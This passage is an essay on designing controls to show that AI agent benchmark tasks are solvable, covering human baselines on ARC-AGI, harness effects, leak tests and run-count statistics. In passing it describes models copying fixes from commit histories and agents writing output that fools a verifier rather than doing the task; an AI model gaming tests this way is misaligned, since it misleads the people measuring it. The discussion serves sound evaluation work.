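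Some models must have passed some of these tasks despite their serious flaws, because the best score has reached 80.3%, and no model could score much above 75% if a quarter of the benchmark were out of reach. They may have guessed a name from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the patch. They may also have found the patch, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

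The audit also depends on what counts as a reasonable inference. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code because a detail missing from the issue may be clear from nearby files or the project's conventions. The engineers saw the issue, the tests and the original patch before making a judgement. Someone who has read the answer may think a hidden requirement was obvious, or that a natural choice was arbitrary because the tests require it. The engineers' judgement is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that someone without the patch would have failed.

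### Adding the missing fact

Reviewers often say that a task leaves out a detail, and task authors reply that the detail is standard in their field. Bercovich asks for an authoritative source in such cases, and also suggests adding the detail to the instruction and running the task again, which can sometimes settle the dispute. For the pylint task, this would mean adding a sentence with the function's name and the file it belongs in.

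A few runs are enough only if the effect is large. Bercovich tests agents in batches of five. Suppose a model fails all five runs without the fact and passes all five with it. If the fact made no difference, five passes among ten runs would be split this way only once in 252 times. An increase from one pass to three is much weaker evidence. With four passes among ten runs, at least three would be in the batch with the fact about a quarter of the time by chance.

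Bercovich argues that if adding one sentence turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task only tested whether the agent knew that sentence, and is weak with or without it. That is too strict for diagnostic tasks. Telling an agent that the server's disk is full would also make the repair easy, but discovering the full disk is the skill under test. The task author should therefore check whether the agent could have found the missing fact from the instruction and the environment. An agent could find the full disk with one command, but no command would have revealed the name `get_annotation`, because the function didn't exist yet.

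Some missing facts are too obvious to need stating in a task's instruction. Bercovich mentions a language model that reviewed a task and called its instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall. Rerunning the task with that fact added to the instruction would presumably give the same result, which would show that the complaint was unfounded.

In a related test of the verifier, the task author temporarily adds hints and names the method to use, then sees whether an agent can pass. If it can, Bercovich concludes that the verifier is fair to anyone who chooses that method, and that the difficulty lay in choosing it. If the agent still fails, the verifier should be examined more closely. The hints must not dictate the reference solution, or the run will only repeat the Oracle agent's check.

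Bercovich regards a problem as well specified if two experts could read the description and independently write verifiers that accept the same solutions. The pylint issue fails this standard. One expert might write a verifier that generates a diagram and checks it for the argument's type, while the other might write one that imports `get_annotation`, as the project's developers did. A solution that uses a name other than `get_annotation` would pass the first verifier and fail the second.

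Bercovich also wants every reviewer to be able to solve the task. It is more informative to have the reviewer attempt it, with the same instruction, environment and tools as the learner, and without seeing the patch or the tests. If the reviewer's work passes, the task has an observation-matched control. If it fails, the author can compare the work with the instruction to see whether the reviewer made a mistake or the verifier tests for something missing from the instruction.

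## People and AI agents as controls

A reviewer who attempts a task without seeing the patch is a control that needs no script, so the author's knowledge of the answer can't slip into one. An AI agent other than the learner can do the same if it gets only the learner's instruction, environment and tools. Unscripted controls are especially useful when the learner has to discover the rules, because an author can't script a solution without already knowing the rules.

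No control exactly matches the agent being tested. People see and remember differently from language models, and people give up when they get bored. An AI agent used as a control may have seen a very similar task during training.

### Solved by someone, or by most people

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI systems, and it pays members of the public to check whether people find them easy. Each task in its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

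For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people, who worked alone in 90-minute sessions and earned a fee plus $5 for each task they solved. Every task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. ARC Prize (2025) announced the benchmark with human scores of 100% for the panel and 60% for the average tester. Both people and AI systems had two tries at each task.

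The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. If five people each solve six of ten tasks, and three of them solve each task, the panel scores 100% even though each person scores only 60%.

The two-solver rule also lets through tasks that most people would fail. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives an average of nine or ten testers per task. If only one person in five can solve a task, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is about 62%.

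The 60% average may understate what the testers could do, because Chollet and colleagues count any viewing longer than five seconds as an attempt. A tester who glanced at a puzzle and skipped it therefore counts as having failed. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, adds that the testers weren't a random sample of the population. It cites an independent study of ARC-AGI-1 in which 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, although 99% of those tasks had at least one solver. This gap between what a panel can solve and what its average member can solve seems to be common in such tests.

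Whether it matters that a human score is pooled across people depends on the floor. ARC Prize's grand prize required a score of 85%. On ARC-AGI-1, two people had scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, so individuals had cleared that bar. On ARC-AGI-2, the average session covered about 26 test grids, while each evaluation set has 120 tasks, so the 100% human score is the group's combined result. A score of 85% is still attainable in the sense of J*(I,A), because every task looks different and a single policy could in principle answer each one as its solvers did. No single policy could do this for the six-digit code, because the login screen always looked the same. But the ARC-AGI-2 panel results don't show that one solver seeing the tasks for the first time can be expected to score 85%.

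### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, and players aren't told the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten people tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. On this basis, the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, whereas the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

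Those two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two people won every game, whereas a model's score also depends on how many actions it takes. For each level the model completes, the benchmark divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Comparing a panel's success rate with one model's efficiency score therefore exaggerates the gap. The forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", which is too harsh because a gap between 48% and 1% would still have been enormous.

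ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players completed the whole game in 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who played r11l completed it. Only two of 14 completed bp35 and two of 12 completed sp80, so a model that fails to complete either game gets the same result as most of the people who played it. The private games, which decide the official scores, are harder.

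For the narrower purpose of a control, two winners are more than enough. The games are deterministic, so anyone can replay a winning run, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human play. A human control is therefore as easy to rerun as a script. The replay uses privileged information, since it starts with the winning moves, but people playing for the first time had only what the game showed them.

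Failed attempts are harder to interpret. They lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. Players earned $5 for each game they completed, so leaving a hard game for an easier one could earn them more. Many probably gave up before reaching the limit of their ability. However, the foundation excluded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people barely tried, and both exclusions raise the success rate.

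Meeting a floor based on the best of several players can also depend on luck. ARC Prize at first measured models against the second-best human on each level. It then found a level where players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess could rule out finishing in the fewest actions however well they played afterwards. Suppose the guess is a coin toss and all ten players finish the level. At least two of them guess right 98.9% of the time, so the second-best player has almost always guessed right, while a learner does so only half the time. ARC Prize has since switched to the median of the players who completed the level. This removes most of the luck but ignores everyone who got stuck, so a typical tester still could not meet the new baseline.

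### What people and models receive

ARC Prize writes, "Humans and AI received identical information." This is true of the instructions, since both get the same short prompt, know which actions are available, and are not told that the game is an ARC test. Other conditions are less closely matched.

People saw the games as coloured pictures, while models receive them as text. The foundation's paper offers some evidence on whether this matters. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University, which let it search its own history by running code. The format of the frames was therefore not what had stopped it, at least on that game. On bp35 it scored 0% with and without the harness, so the result doesn't show whether the format mattered there.

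Memory strongly affected the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record has room for only about 42 frames. No human tester played under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

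OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two harnesses on the same private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

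| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Readers would have attributed the whole difference to the model.

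The 99.9% run shows that a model that keeps its reasoning can complete nearly all of the benchmark. It doesn't show that a model with only its notes could do the same, and neither do the human winners, who could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize says the Standard harness supplies everything a model needs and lets it decide what to write down. This is plausible, because good notes could hold the rules of a small game, but only a successful run by a model with only its notes would prove it.

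Models sometimes have the advantage instead. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it wrote a series of programs to plan its route and predict how patrols would move. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

The budgets differ too. Official runs stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The foundation's paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed with that many actions earns only 4%. But the levels come in sequence, so a model that runs out of actions on the second level never reaches the later ones, which count for more.

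### Fair comparison

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows psychology's distinction between competence (what a system knows or can do in principle) and performance (what it does on a particular test). A system may fail a test because of a constraint that has little to do with the ability being studied. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the test to each.

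The Provider Adapter harness adapts the test to the model. An experimenter could instead give people the model's limits by handing the game to a new player after every move, with only the notes that earlier players had left. If a chain of players still won, the floor would be reachable from notes alone. If no chain won, the Standard harness might require something that people can't do either.

Adapting the test to each side is risky because a harness may contain part of the solution. The foundation says it keeps specially designed harnesses off the official leaderboard for this reason, since their scores partly reflect the intelligence of the people who built them. This objection is much stronger against a harness with hints about the games than against general features for keeping and condensing a conversation, which the model's developer also uses in its ordinary products.

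Readers can judge these matters only if benchmark developers report them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, found widespread shortcomings and proposed a reporting checklist. ARC Prize does better than most, since it describes its recruitment, pay and time limits and has published step-by-step records of play. But its paper gives the number of participants as 486, and its web page gives 458. The paper also states that exactly ten people tested each game, whereas the published records show 54 plays of one game, lp85.

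Many agent tasks need skills that most people lack. METR, a research organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, therefore recruits people with experience in the field. In *HCAST* (2025), Rein, Becker and colleagues collected 563 human attempts at tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The testers worked for more than 1,500 hours in total, under the same conditions as AI agents. They drew on general professional knowledge, which a fair control can include.

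Such testing becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. METR uses human working times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with 50% success. It has measured times for only a few of its longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. An expert's estimate that a task would take twelve hours may be good enough for plotting a trend, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the task with the files and tools supplied. Showing that requires a reference solution or a passing run by a model.

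### Agents as solvability checks

*ORAgentBench* uses repeated attempts by an agent to develop its tasks. The agent explores each draft, writes the verifier that will check answers, and tries to solve the task using only the public files. When its answer fails, the designers look for the fault in the answer, the instruction, the data or the verifier, correct it, and repeat until the answer passes. Human reviewers then inspect the whole package.

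The agent solves the task from public information, but it isn't fully matched to the learner because it also built the verifier. If it misreads an ambiguous rule, the same mistake can enter both the verifier and the solution, and the solution will still pass. A second agent that had seen neither the verifier nor the solution would be a better control and would cost little more to run.

The benchmark's floor also depends on its reference solution. Under the usual formula, an answer as good as the reference gets a quality score of 0.5, and any feasible answer above 0.4 passes, so the reference clears the floor by definition. It shows that a learner could clear the floor only if it came from a run that met the learner's time limits. The best agent in the paper passed only 35.5% of the tasks, so for most tasks there is little other evidence that a learner could reach the floor.

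An agent's check of a task is hardest to interpret when the agent fails. *SearchArt* (2026), a report from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a pipeline that addresses this problem, though its questions are for training search agents rather than testing them. A baseline model first tries to answer each question several times from memory, and the pipeline sets aside or gives lower priority to any question it gets right, since no search was necessary. The same model then tries again with search tools. One correct answer counts as evidence that the answer can be found. If every attempt fails, the question may be too hard for that model, ambiguous, or paired with a wrong reference answer, so the pipeline treats the result as unresolved and passes the question to a stronger agent. If that agent never succeeds either, the pipeline discards the question.

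*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. Its system writes data-analysis tasks in biology, materials science and medical imaging, has agents attempt each one several times from the question and its data files, and revises the task to make it harder. It favours tasks that the agents rarely solve, provided that an AI judge rates the answer as well defined.

In one example, the task was to count molecules using short sequences that laboratories attach to them as labels. At first, counting the distinct labels gave the right answer. The system then added simulated reading errors, so one label could appear in several slightly different forms. All three attempts gave a wrong answer because they counted the misread labels as extra molecules.

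The added errors make the task more realistic, since real sequencing data contain them. But the system has the true count only as privileged information, because it made the data. Three failures can't show whether the files contain enough evidence to recover that count. A stronger agent could show that they do by succeeding, and later models have largely succeeded on the benchmarks as a whole. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra averaged 94% on the tasks generated with GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself averaged 79%, so most of those tasks must have been solvable from the start.

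### Lost tasks and false passes

*SearchArt*'s rule is sensible for training, where keeping a bad question does more harm than losing a good one. In a benchmark, though, it removes the tasks most likely to distinguish the next generation of models from the current one. Suppose a set of draft tasks includes 30 that are sound but very hard, and the screening agent has a 5% chance of passing each one per attempt. If it gets three attempts per task, it will pass about four of the 30 at least once, and the rest will be dropped. The benchmark will then look easier than the work it was meant to represent, and its scores will overstate the ability of the agent that did the screening.

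Human screening has a similar effect, but ARC Prize intends it because it wants tasks that people find easy. ARC Prize also removed tasks from ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets if programs had solved them by brute force in a 2020 competition. The gap between people and AI on the remaining tasks is real, but it results partly from this selection and may be smaller on puzzles not selected this way.

Making more attempts keeps more of the hard tasks, about 28 of the 30 with 50 attempts each, but it also makes false passes more likely. On the failed server, for instance, an agent might find the verifier's test order and write a page that accepts only that order. The verifier would pass it, and the author would conclude that the floor is reachable although nobody has repaired the shop.

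Cheating does the most damage on impossible tasks, because every pass on them is false. If an agent cheats successfully in 2% of its runs, three attempts per task will wrongly certify about 6% of impossible tasks as achievable, and 50 attempts will wrongly certify about 64%. An author who raises the number of attempts without examining the passes therefore admits more broken tasks to the benchmark along with the hard ones.

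As with GPT-5.2 on the Django task, a pass may also depend on training that other learners lack. The foundation's paper describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to ARC's colours by the correct code numbers, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name ARC. The foundation infers that the model had trained on a good deal of ARC data.

An author can catch many false passes by checking how the agent got its answer. AutoSciBench's judge examines its solvers' records for shortcuts, and *SearchArt* has a language model check whether the evidence in a successful run supports the answer. This takes little work on the hardest tasks, because only the passing runs need reading and there may be just one or two.

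## Building, checking and reporting a control

It is best to build a control before anyone scores the learner, because the author can still change the task then without invalidating any results. The failed server example, with a few more details, shows how this works.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the author writes a program that generates broken servers. It picks one of the four faults at random and varies the details, such as which directory fills the disk or which configuration file has the wrong password, so no fixed list of repairs works on every server. The floor is repairing 80% of the servers the program can generate. The author should state which servers the percentage covers, because repairing 80% of servers with full disks would be a different floor.

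Next, the author lists what the learner gets and compares it with what each control gets.

| | Learner | Privileged control | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told at the start | The instruction | The instruction and the planted fault | The instruction |
| Sees | First 4,000 characters of each output | Doesn't need the output | First 4,000 characters of each output |
| Remembers | The whole session | The fault | The whole session |
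| Acts through | The agent's command tool | Direct access to the machine | The agent's command tool |
| Limits | 30 commands, 20 minutes, 100,000 tokens | None | 30 commands, 20 minutes |
| Prior knowledge | Whatever it learned in training | The repair for each fault | Twelve common causes of such failures, with repairs |

The author runs the privileged control first, to catch a broken machine, repair or verifier.

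A colleague who hasn't seen the generating program then writes the matched control, so that the control doesn't use the list of four faults. The colleague's script checks twelve common causes and repairs the first one it finds, which takes at most fourteen commands if each check takes one and a repair takes two. The colleague can improve the script on practice servers, but the author has to test it on new ones.

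The matched control should send its commands through the learner's own tool. Suppose the script passes when it runs directly on the machine, but misses every expired certificate when it uses the tool. The tool cuts off output after 4,000 characters, and the command that inspects a certificate prints the expiry date later than that. If another command prints only the date, the colleague can use it and leave the task unchanged. Otherwise the author has to raise the limit.

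A script uses no tokens, so it can't show that the token limit is high enough. The author can at least estimate how many tokens an agent would need to read the output. At about four characters per token, thirty full outputs come to 30,000 tokens, so a limit of 20,000 might be too low even for reading, while 100,000 leaves room for reasoning.

The author also needs an empty control, which should repair nothing. A script that restarts every service without reading any output is also useful. It should repair only the stopped databases, about a quarter of the servers. If it repairs 80%, a learner could reach the floor without diagnosing anything. The test script for GridOps, a small power-grid simulation, runs both kinds of control alongside the reference policy: one policy does nothing, one always discharges the battery and one always burns diesel.

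An author can also ask an agent to pass by any means, to see what the verifier will accept. This is useful because a failing empty run doesn't show that the verifier rejects every wrong answer. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited the records of Terminal-Bench 3, which include 4,668 pass-by-any-means runs, 1,605 runs of reference solutions and 1,309 empty runs.

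Before scoring the learner, the author freezes the floor, the generating program, the verifier and the controls, for example by publishing a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does). Otherwise the author could lower the floor after a favoured model just misses it, or discard a control that gave an inconvenient result.

The standard a control must meet should also be set in advance. Before hiding the interface, Attri set the robot policies a minimum success rate of 50% for most tasks and 20% for inserting a peg. The peg policy failed all 100 test episodes at each of three points in its training, so Attri dropped the task because it had no working control to compare the other methods with.

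After every repair to the task, the author reruns all the controls. If the author makes the verifier's test order stricter to catch a fake shop page, the new check may also reject a properly repaired shop. The scripts are easy to rerun, but a learner's earlier scores may no longer be comparable with later ones.

### The leak test

A control can use the learner's tool and still obtain the hidden fact some other way, perhaps from a settings file or the name of the task. The definition of a policy suggests a test for this. Let h be everything the control has observed so far, let s and s′ be two possible hidden states, and let π(h,s) be the action the control takes when the history is h and the hidden state is s. An observation-matched control must satisfy

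π(h,s) = π(h,s′).

In other words, if the hidden fact changes and the observations stay the same, the control's next action must stay the same too.

To test the matched script, the author records all the output it receives while repairing a server with a full disk. The author then replaces the server with a stand-in that returns the recorded output, and changes the planted fault to an expired certificate everywhere the benchmark stores it. A matched script will issue the same commands as before and delete the old logs. A script that looks up the fault will instead try to renew the certificate. With four faults, pairing each recording with the three other faults gives twelve runs.

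It doesn't matter that a full-disk recording and an expired certificate could never occur together on a real server. The script receives only text, and the test checks whether anything else affects what it does.

The leak test misses facts that the author hardcoded into the control. A script with the code 402917 hardcoded will type that code whatever the real one is, so its actions never change and it passes. The author therefore also needs to rerun the control on a real machine with a different code, where this script will fail.

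If the control makes random choices, the author can give it the same random seed in both runs. This may not be possible with a language model, in which case the author has to compare how often the model chooses each action over many runs. A difference is then evidence of a leak only if it is larger than chance would produce.

A leak test can prove that a control is privileged, but it can't fully prove that a control is matched. The script might look up the fault only after its twelve checks have failed, which may never happen in the recordings. The test also misses leaks through any copy of the fault that the author forgot to change. Preventing access to the fault is therefore better than relying on the test alone.

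The simplest safeguard is to run the control in a separate process that receives only the learner's observations and returns only actions. If the environment attaches extra fields to its observations, such as the planted fault or the seed, the author should remove them before passing the observations to the control or the learner. Attri does this for the hidden robot interface. It also keeps the recorder that has access to the interface outside the agent's code, and runs an automated test to confirm that the unprivileged controllers don't take the interface as an input. GridOps gives its reference policy only the current observation, which helps, but a function in the same program may still be able to read other variables.

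### How many runs are enough

If a control passes all n independent runs, each on a new random instance, the lowest success rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. Solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/n).

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A control with a lower true pass rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every run.

| Passes without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate |
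|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Fourteen straight passes are therefore enough for a floor of 80%. Many controls have far fewer runs. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues certified 78 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, partly because the reference solution passed every recorded run. For 53 of those tasks, the reference solution had only one recorded run. One pass may be enough if a solution behaves the same way every time, but a single run can't show whether it does.

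Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good controls. A script that repairs 95% of servers has only a 49% chance of passing fourteen runs in a row. With fifty runs, the author can allow up to five failures, because a script with a true success rate of 80% has only a 4.8% chance of passing 45 or more. A script with a true rate of 95% will meet this standard 96% of the time.

The author must choose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose the author plans 14 runs, sees one failure, and adds eight more because 21 passes in 22 would also support a rate of 80%. A script with a true rate of exactly 80% then has two chances to qualify, which raises its probability of qualifying to about 7%.

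The runs must also cover the same range of conditions as the claim. Fifty runs on one broken server show how reliably the script repairs that server, but provide little evidence about others. For example, Attri's interval of 99.4% to 100%, for a control that passed 600 of 600 episodes, accounts for chance variation between episodes with the two interfaces tested, but not for variation among all the interfaces the benchmark could have used.

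The bootstrap, a common method for calculating such intervals, is misleading when every result is a pass. It repeatedly resamples the observed results, so every sample contains only passes and the interval has zero width. In one comparison, Attri's informed control passed every episode and the unadapted policy failed every one, so the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 100 points to 100 points. Attri used the Wilson interval for the success rates themselves, which still allows for some uncertainty.

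None of this is necessary if a benchmark is a fixed list of deterministic instances. Suppose a deterministic script repairs 41 of a benchmark's fifty saved servers, which behave the same way on every run. Because those fifty servers are the whole benchmark, the script's success rate is exactly 82%, which clears the floor.

The uncertainty returns if the claim covers servers that aren't on the list. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 small grid games, tests every agent on the same 25 generated instances of each game at each difficulty level. A control that passed all 25 would have a known success rate of 100% on those instances, but if we treat them as a random sample, the result would support a rate of only 89% or more across all the instances the generator can produce. Repeated runs are also necessary if the same instance can behave differently each time, as live cloud systems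 do.

### Setting the floor from a control's score

An author who has no particular bar in mind can run a matched control and set the floor at or below its score. That floor is reachable because the control has already reached it with the learner's observations and actions. A privileged control doesn't guarantee this. In the three-command version of the server task, using one would put the floor at 100%, although no learner could average more than 50%.

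Setting the floor at the control's score is too strict. Suppose the matched script's true success rate is 90%, the floor is also 90%, and each learner gets fifty random servers. A learner exactly as good as the script will repair fewer than 45 of them, and so miss the floor, 38% of the time. With a floor of 80%, it will miss about 1% of the time.

The control's score is also uncertain. If the script repairs 47 of 50 servers, the lower bound on its true rate is 85%. A learner with that true rate would reach a floor of 80% in about 88% of tests on 50 servers. The author can calculate this probability before choosing the floor and, if it is too low, set a lower floor or test on more servers.

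If the author tries several controls and keeps the best, its score will probably be too high. Suppose five scripts each have a true success rate of 80%, and the author tests each on a different set of fifty servers. The best score will average about 87% by luck. The author should therefore test the chosen script again on new servers and use only the second score.

A floor based on a control's score also depends on how good the control is. A clumsy script gives a low floor, which learners may clear without being useful. If a company wouldn't trust an agent that repairs fewer than 95% of its servers, the author should keep the bar at 95% and look for a control that reaches it. If the author can't find one, it is more honest to report that nobody knows whether the bar is reachable than to lower it without saying so.

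### What Agentick's reference policies show

Agentick uses a reference policy's score to set the top of its scale for every game. In one game the player finds keys to open doors, and in another it pushes boxes onto targets. Each game has four difficulty levels. An agent's return is the total reward it collects, and Berseth defines its score as

(agent's return − random agent's return) / (reference policy's return − random agent's return).

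The reference policy scores 1 by definition, however well it plays. If a random agent collects 2 points, the reference policy 10 and the agent being tested 6, the agent scores 0.5. If someone later improves the reference policy to collect 12, the same agent scores 0.4.

Berseth describes the reference policies as near-optimal in most cases but says some fall short in games with unpredictable opponents, so an agent can score above 1. A score of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent completed the game. To show that a game can be completed, an author would need the reference policy's completion rate for that game.

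According to Agentick's announcement, an AI coding model wrote the reference policies, with repeated refinement. All 37 use the Coding API, which wraps the environment. A policy can query it for the position of every key or door, the location of every wall, or the shortest path to a given cell. Learners instead receive the game in one of five forms, and Berseth notes that these don't all contain the same information.

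The paper presents one starting position of the key-and-door game in all five forms. If the floor is defined as reaching the goal within the 200 steps allowed, a successful reference run shows something different for each form.

| Form | What it contains | What a successful reference run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number arrays | The full map, with colours | The floor is reachable |
| Text grid | The full map, with colours | The floor is reachable |
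| Structured summary | Coordinates of keys, doors and goal, but no map of the walls | A route exists, but the learner must discover the walls |
| English description | Rough directions and distances, but no map of the walls | A route exists, but the learner must discover the walls and exact positions |
| Picture | The map, though the perspective may hide some cells | The floor is reachable if no necessary cell is hidden |

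In the English description, for example, a red key four columns to the right and two rows down appears as "to your right (6 steps)". The list of permitted moves shows when a wall is directly beside the player, so a learner could map the walls by walking around. But mapping them this way takes steps and memory, and Agentick's two built-in harnesses for language models provide only the current observation.

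This affects one of Berseth's main findings. The small language model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the text grid and 0.181 with the English description, and Berseth suggests that a compact grid suits spatial reasoning better. That may be true, but if the descriptions in other games also leave out the walls, part of the difference comes from missing information. A matched control for each form could separate the two explanations.

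Some games hide facts from the player in every observation format intended for the player. Agentick's *Tasks* includes one with fog, where the player sees only adjacent cells, one with corrupted observations, and several with rules that the player has to discover. It is unclear from the published description of the Coding API whether its answers are subject to the same fog and corruption. The leak test could settle this for the fog game. An author would make two copies with the same visible cells but with the goal in opposite corners. If the reference policy heads straight for the goal in both, it is using information hidden by the fog, and its score doesn't show what a player without that information could achieve.

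Memory matters as well. In one game, the player has to repeat a sequence of colours. If the colours disappear before the player has to repeat them, a model that receives only the current observation can only guess. A reference policy that remembers the sequence would complete the game, but this would not show that a model without that memory could.

Another experiment in Berseth's paper provides a matched control for the text grid, though it wasn't designed as one. Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples, each pairing a text grid with the reference policy's action. The trained model saw only the current grid and scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.023 for the untrained model with the same prompt. Each game it completed shows that the floor in that game can be reached from the current grid alone. At the highest difficulty it succeeded in about 30% of episodes, so many of the hardest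 instances still lack this evidence.

Better evidence is especially important for five reasoning games in which GPT-5 mini and two other commercial models never succeeded at the second-highest difficulty. The models had no memory of earlier steps and were limited to 100 tokens per reply, while the reference policies could run any search their programs contained. The models' failures could therefore reflect those limits as much as their abilities, although Berseth takes them to suggest that prompting alone can't produce systematic search.

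This may be fairly easy to fix, since all the reference policies use the same interface. Agentick's developers could change the Coding API to build its map only from the form the learner receives, then rerun the 37 policies for each form. Policies that rely on hidden facts would fail or need rewriting, and the results would show which games have a matched control.

### A short reporting form

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend that a benchmark report more than the pass rate for a hard task. Readers should also learn whether the reference solution passes, whether an empty one fails, whether the agent could reach the tools it needed, whether anyone checked the verifier independently of the scores, and whether the failed runs got as far as the intended difficulty. The last item has to wait until learners have run, but an author can report the others in advance, together with what each control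 knew. For the server task, a completed form might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Floor and instances | 80% of servers drawn at random from the generating program |
| Learner's conditions | Instruction, first 4,000 characters of each output, memory of the session, 30 commands, 20 minutes, 100,000 tokens |
| Privileged control | Prewritten repair for the planted fault; passed 50 of 50 |
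| Matched control | Diagnosing script, through the agent's own tool; passed 47 of 50, so at least 85% with 95% confidence |
| Matched control's prior knowledge | Twelve common causes, from a colleague who had not seen the generating program |
| Empty control | Passed 0 of 50 |
| Restart-everything script | Passed 12 of 50 |
| Leak test | Same commands in all 12 combinations of recording and fault |
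| Verifier check | A person inspected ten passing and ten failing servers and agreed with every verdict |
| Frozen version | Date, and a hash for each file |
| Not shown | That 100,000 tokens are enough, since the script uses none |

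## What a model's failure means once the controls are in

Suppose a model takes the finished server test and repairs 31 of 50 servers, short of the 80% floor. The matched script has already repaired 47 of 50 through the same tool, so the floor can be reached with the model's observations and commands, and the shortfall counts against the model. But the script couldn't show whether the limit of 100,000 tokens is high enough for a model. If the model ran out of tokens on most of the 19 servers it didn't repair, the author should raise the limit and test again before attributing the shortfall to the model.

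Other combinations of results support other conclusions. In this table, "passes" means reaching the floor by doing the task rather than fooling the verifier.

| Privileged control | Matched control | Learner | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The floor is reachable, and the learner reaches it |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | The floor is reachable with the learner's observations and actions, so the failure counts against the learner |
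| Passes | Fails | Passes | The floor is reachable, and the matched control was too weak |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The environment and verifier work, but nobody knows whether the learner's observations are enough |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The floor is reachable, and the privileged control has a fault |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The failure counts against the learner, and the privileged control needs repair |
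| Fails | Fails | Passes | The learner's pass proves the floor reachable, and both controls need repair |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The task may be broken or very hard, and nothing follows about the learner |

If everything fails, it takes a proof or an exhaustive search to show that the floor is out of reach.

If a learner passes after both controls have failed, its pass is better evidence that the bar can be reached than a pass by either control would have been, because nobody has to argue that a control's information, tools and budget matched the learner's. The author should still read the run, because a verifier that rejects correct work and accepts wrong work could also produce two failed controls and a passing learner.

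Controls matter more as models improve, because broken tasks account for a larger share of a better model's failures. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken and can't be passed. If a model can do 20% of the sound tasks, it fails the other 72, and the broken tasks account for 10 of its 82 failures, or about 12%. If it can do 90% of the sound tasks, it fails only nine of them, and the broken tasks account for 10 of its 19 failures, or more than half.

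Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faults of this kind even though its 89 tasks were extensively reviewed before release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 tasks and repaired them for version 2.1. One verifier required agents to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. On five of the repaired tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50%, because the old verifiers had often rejected valid solutions. Individual agents' scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, and the two weakest of the 19 lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents tended to fail them with or without the fault.

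### An audit of 125 zeros

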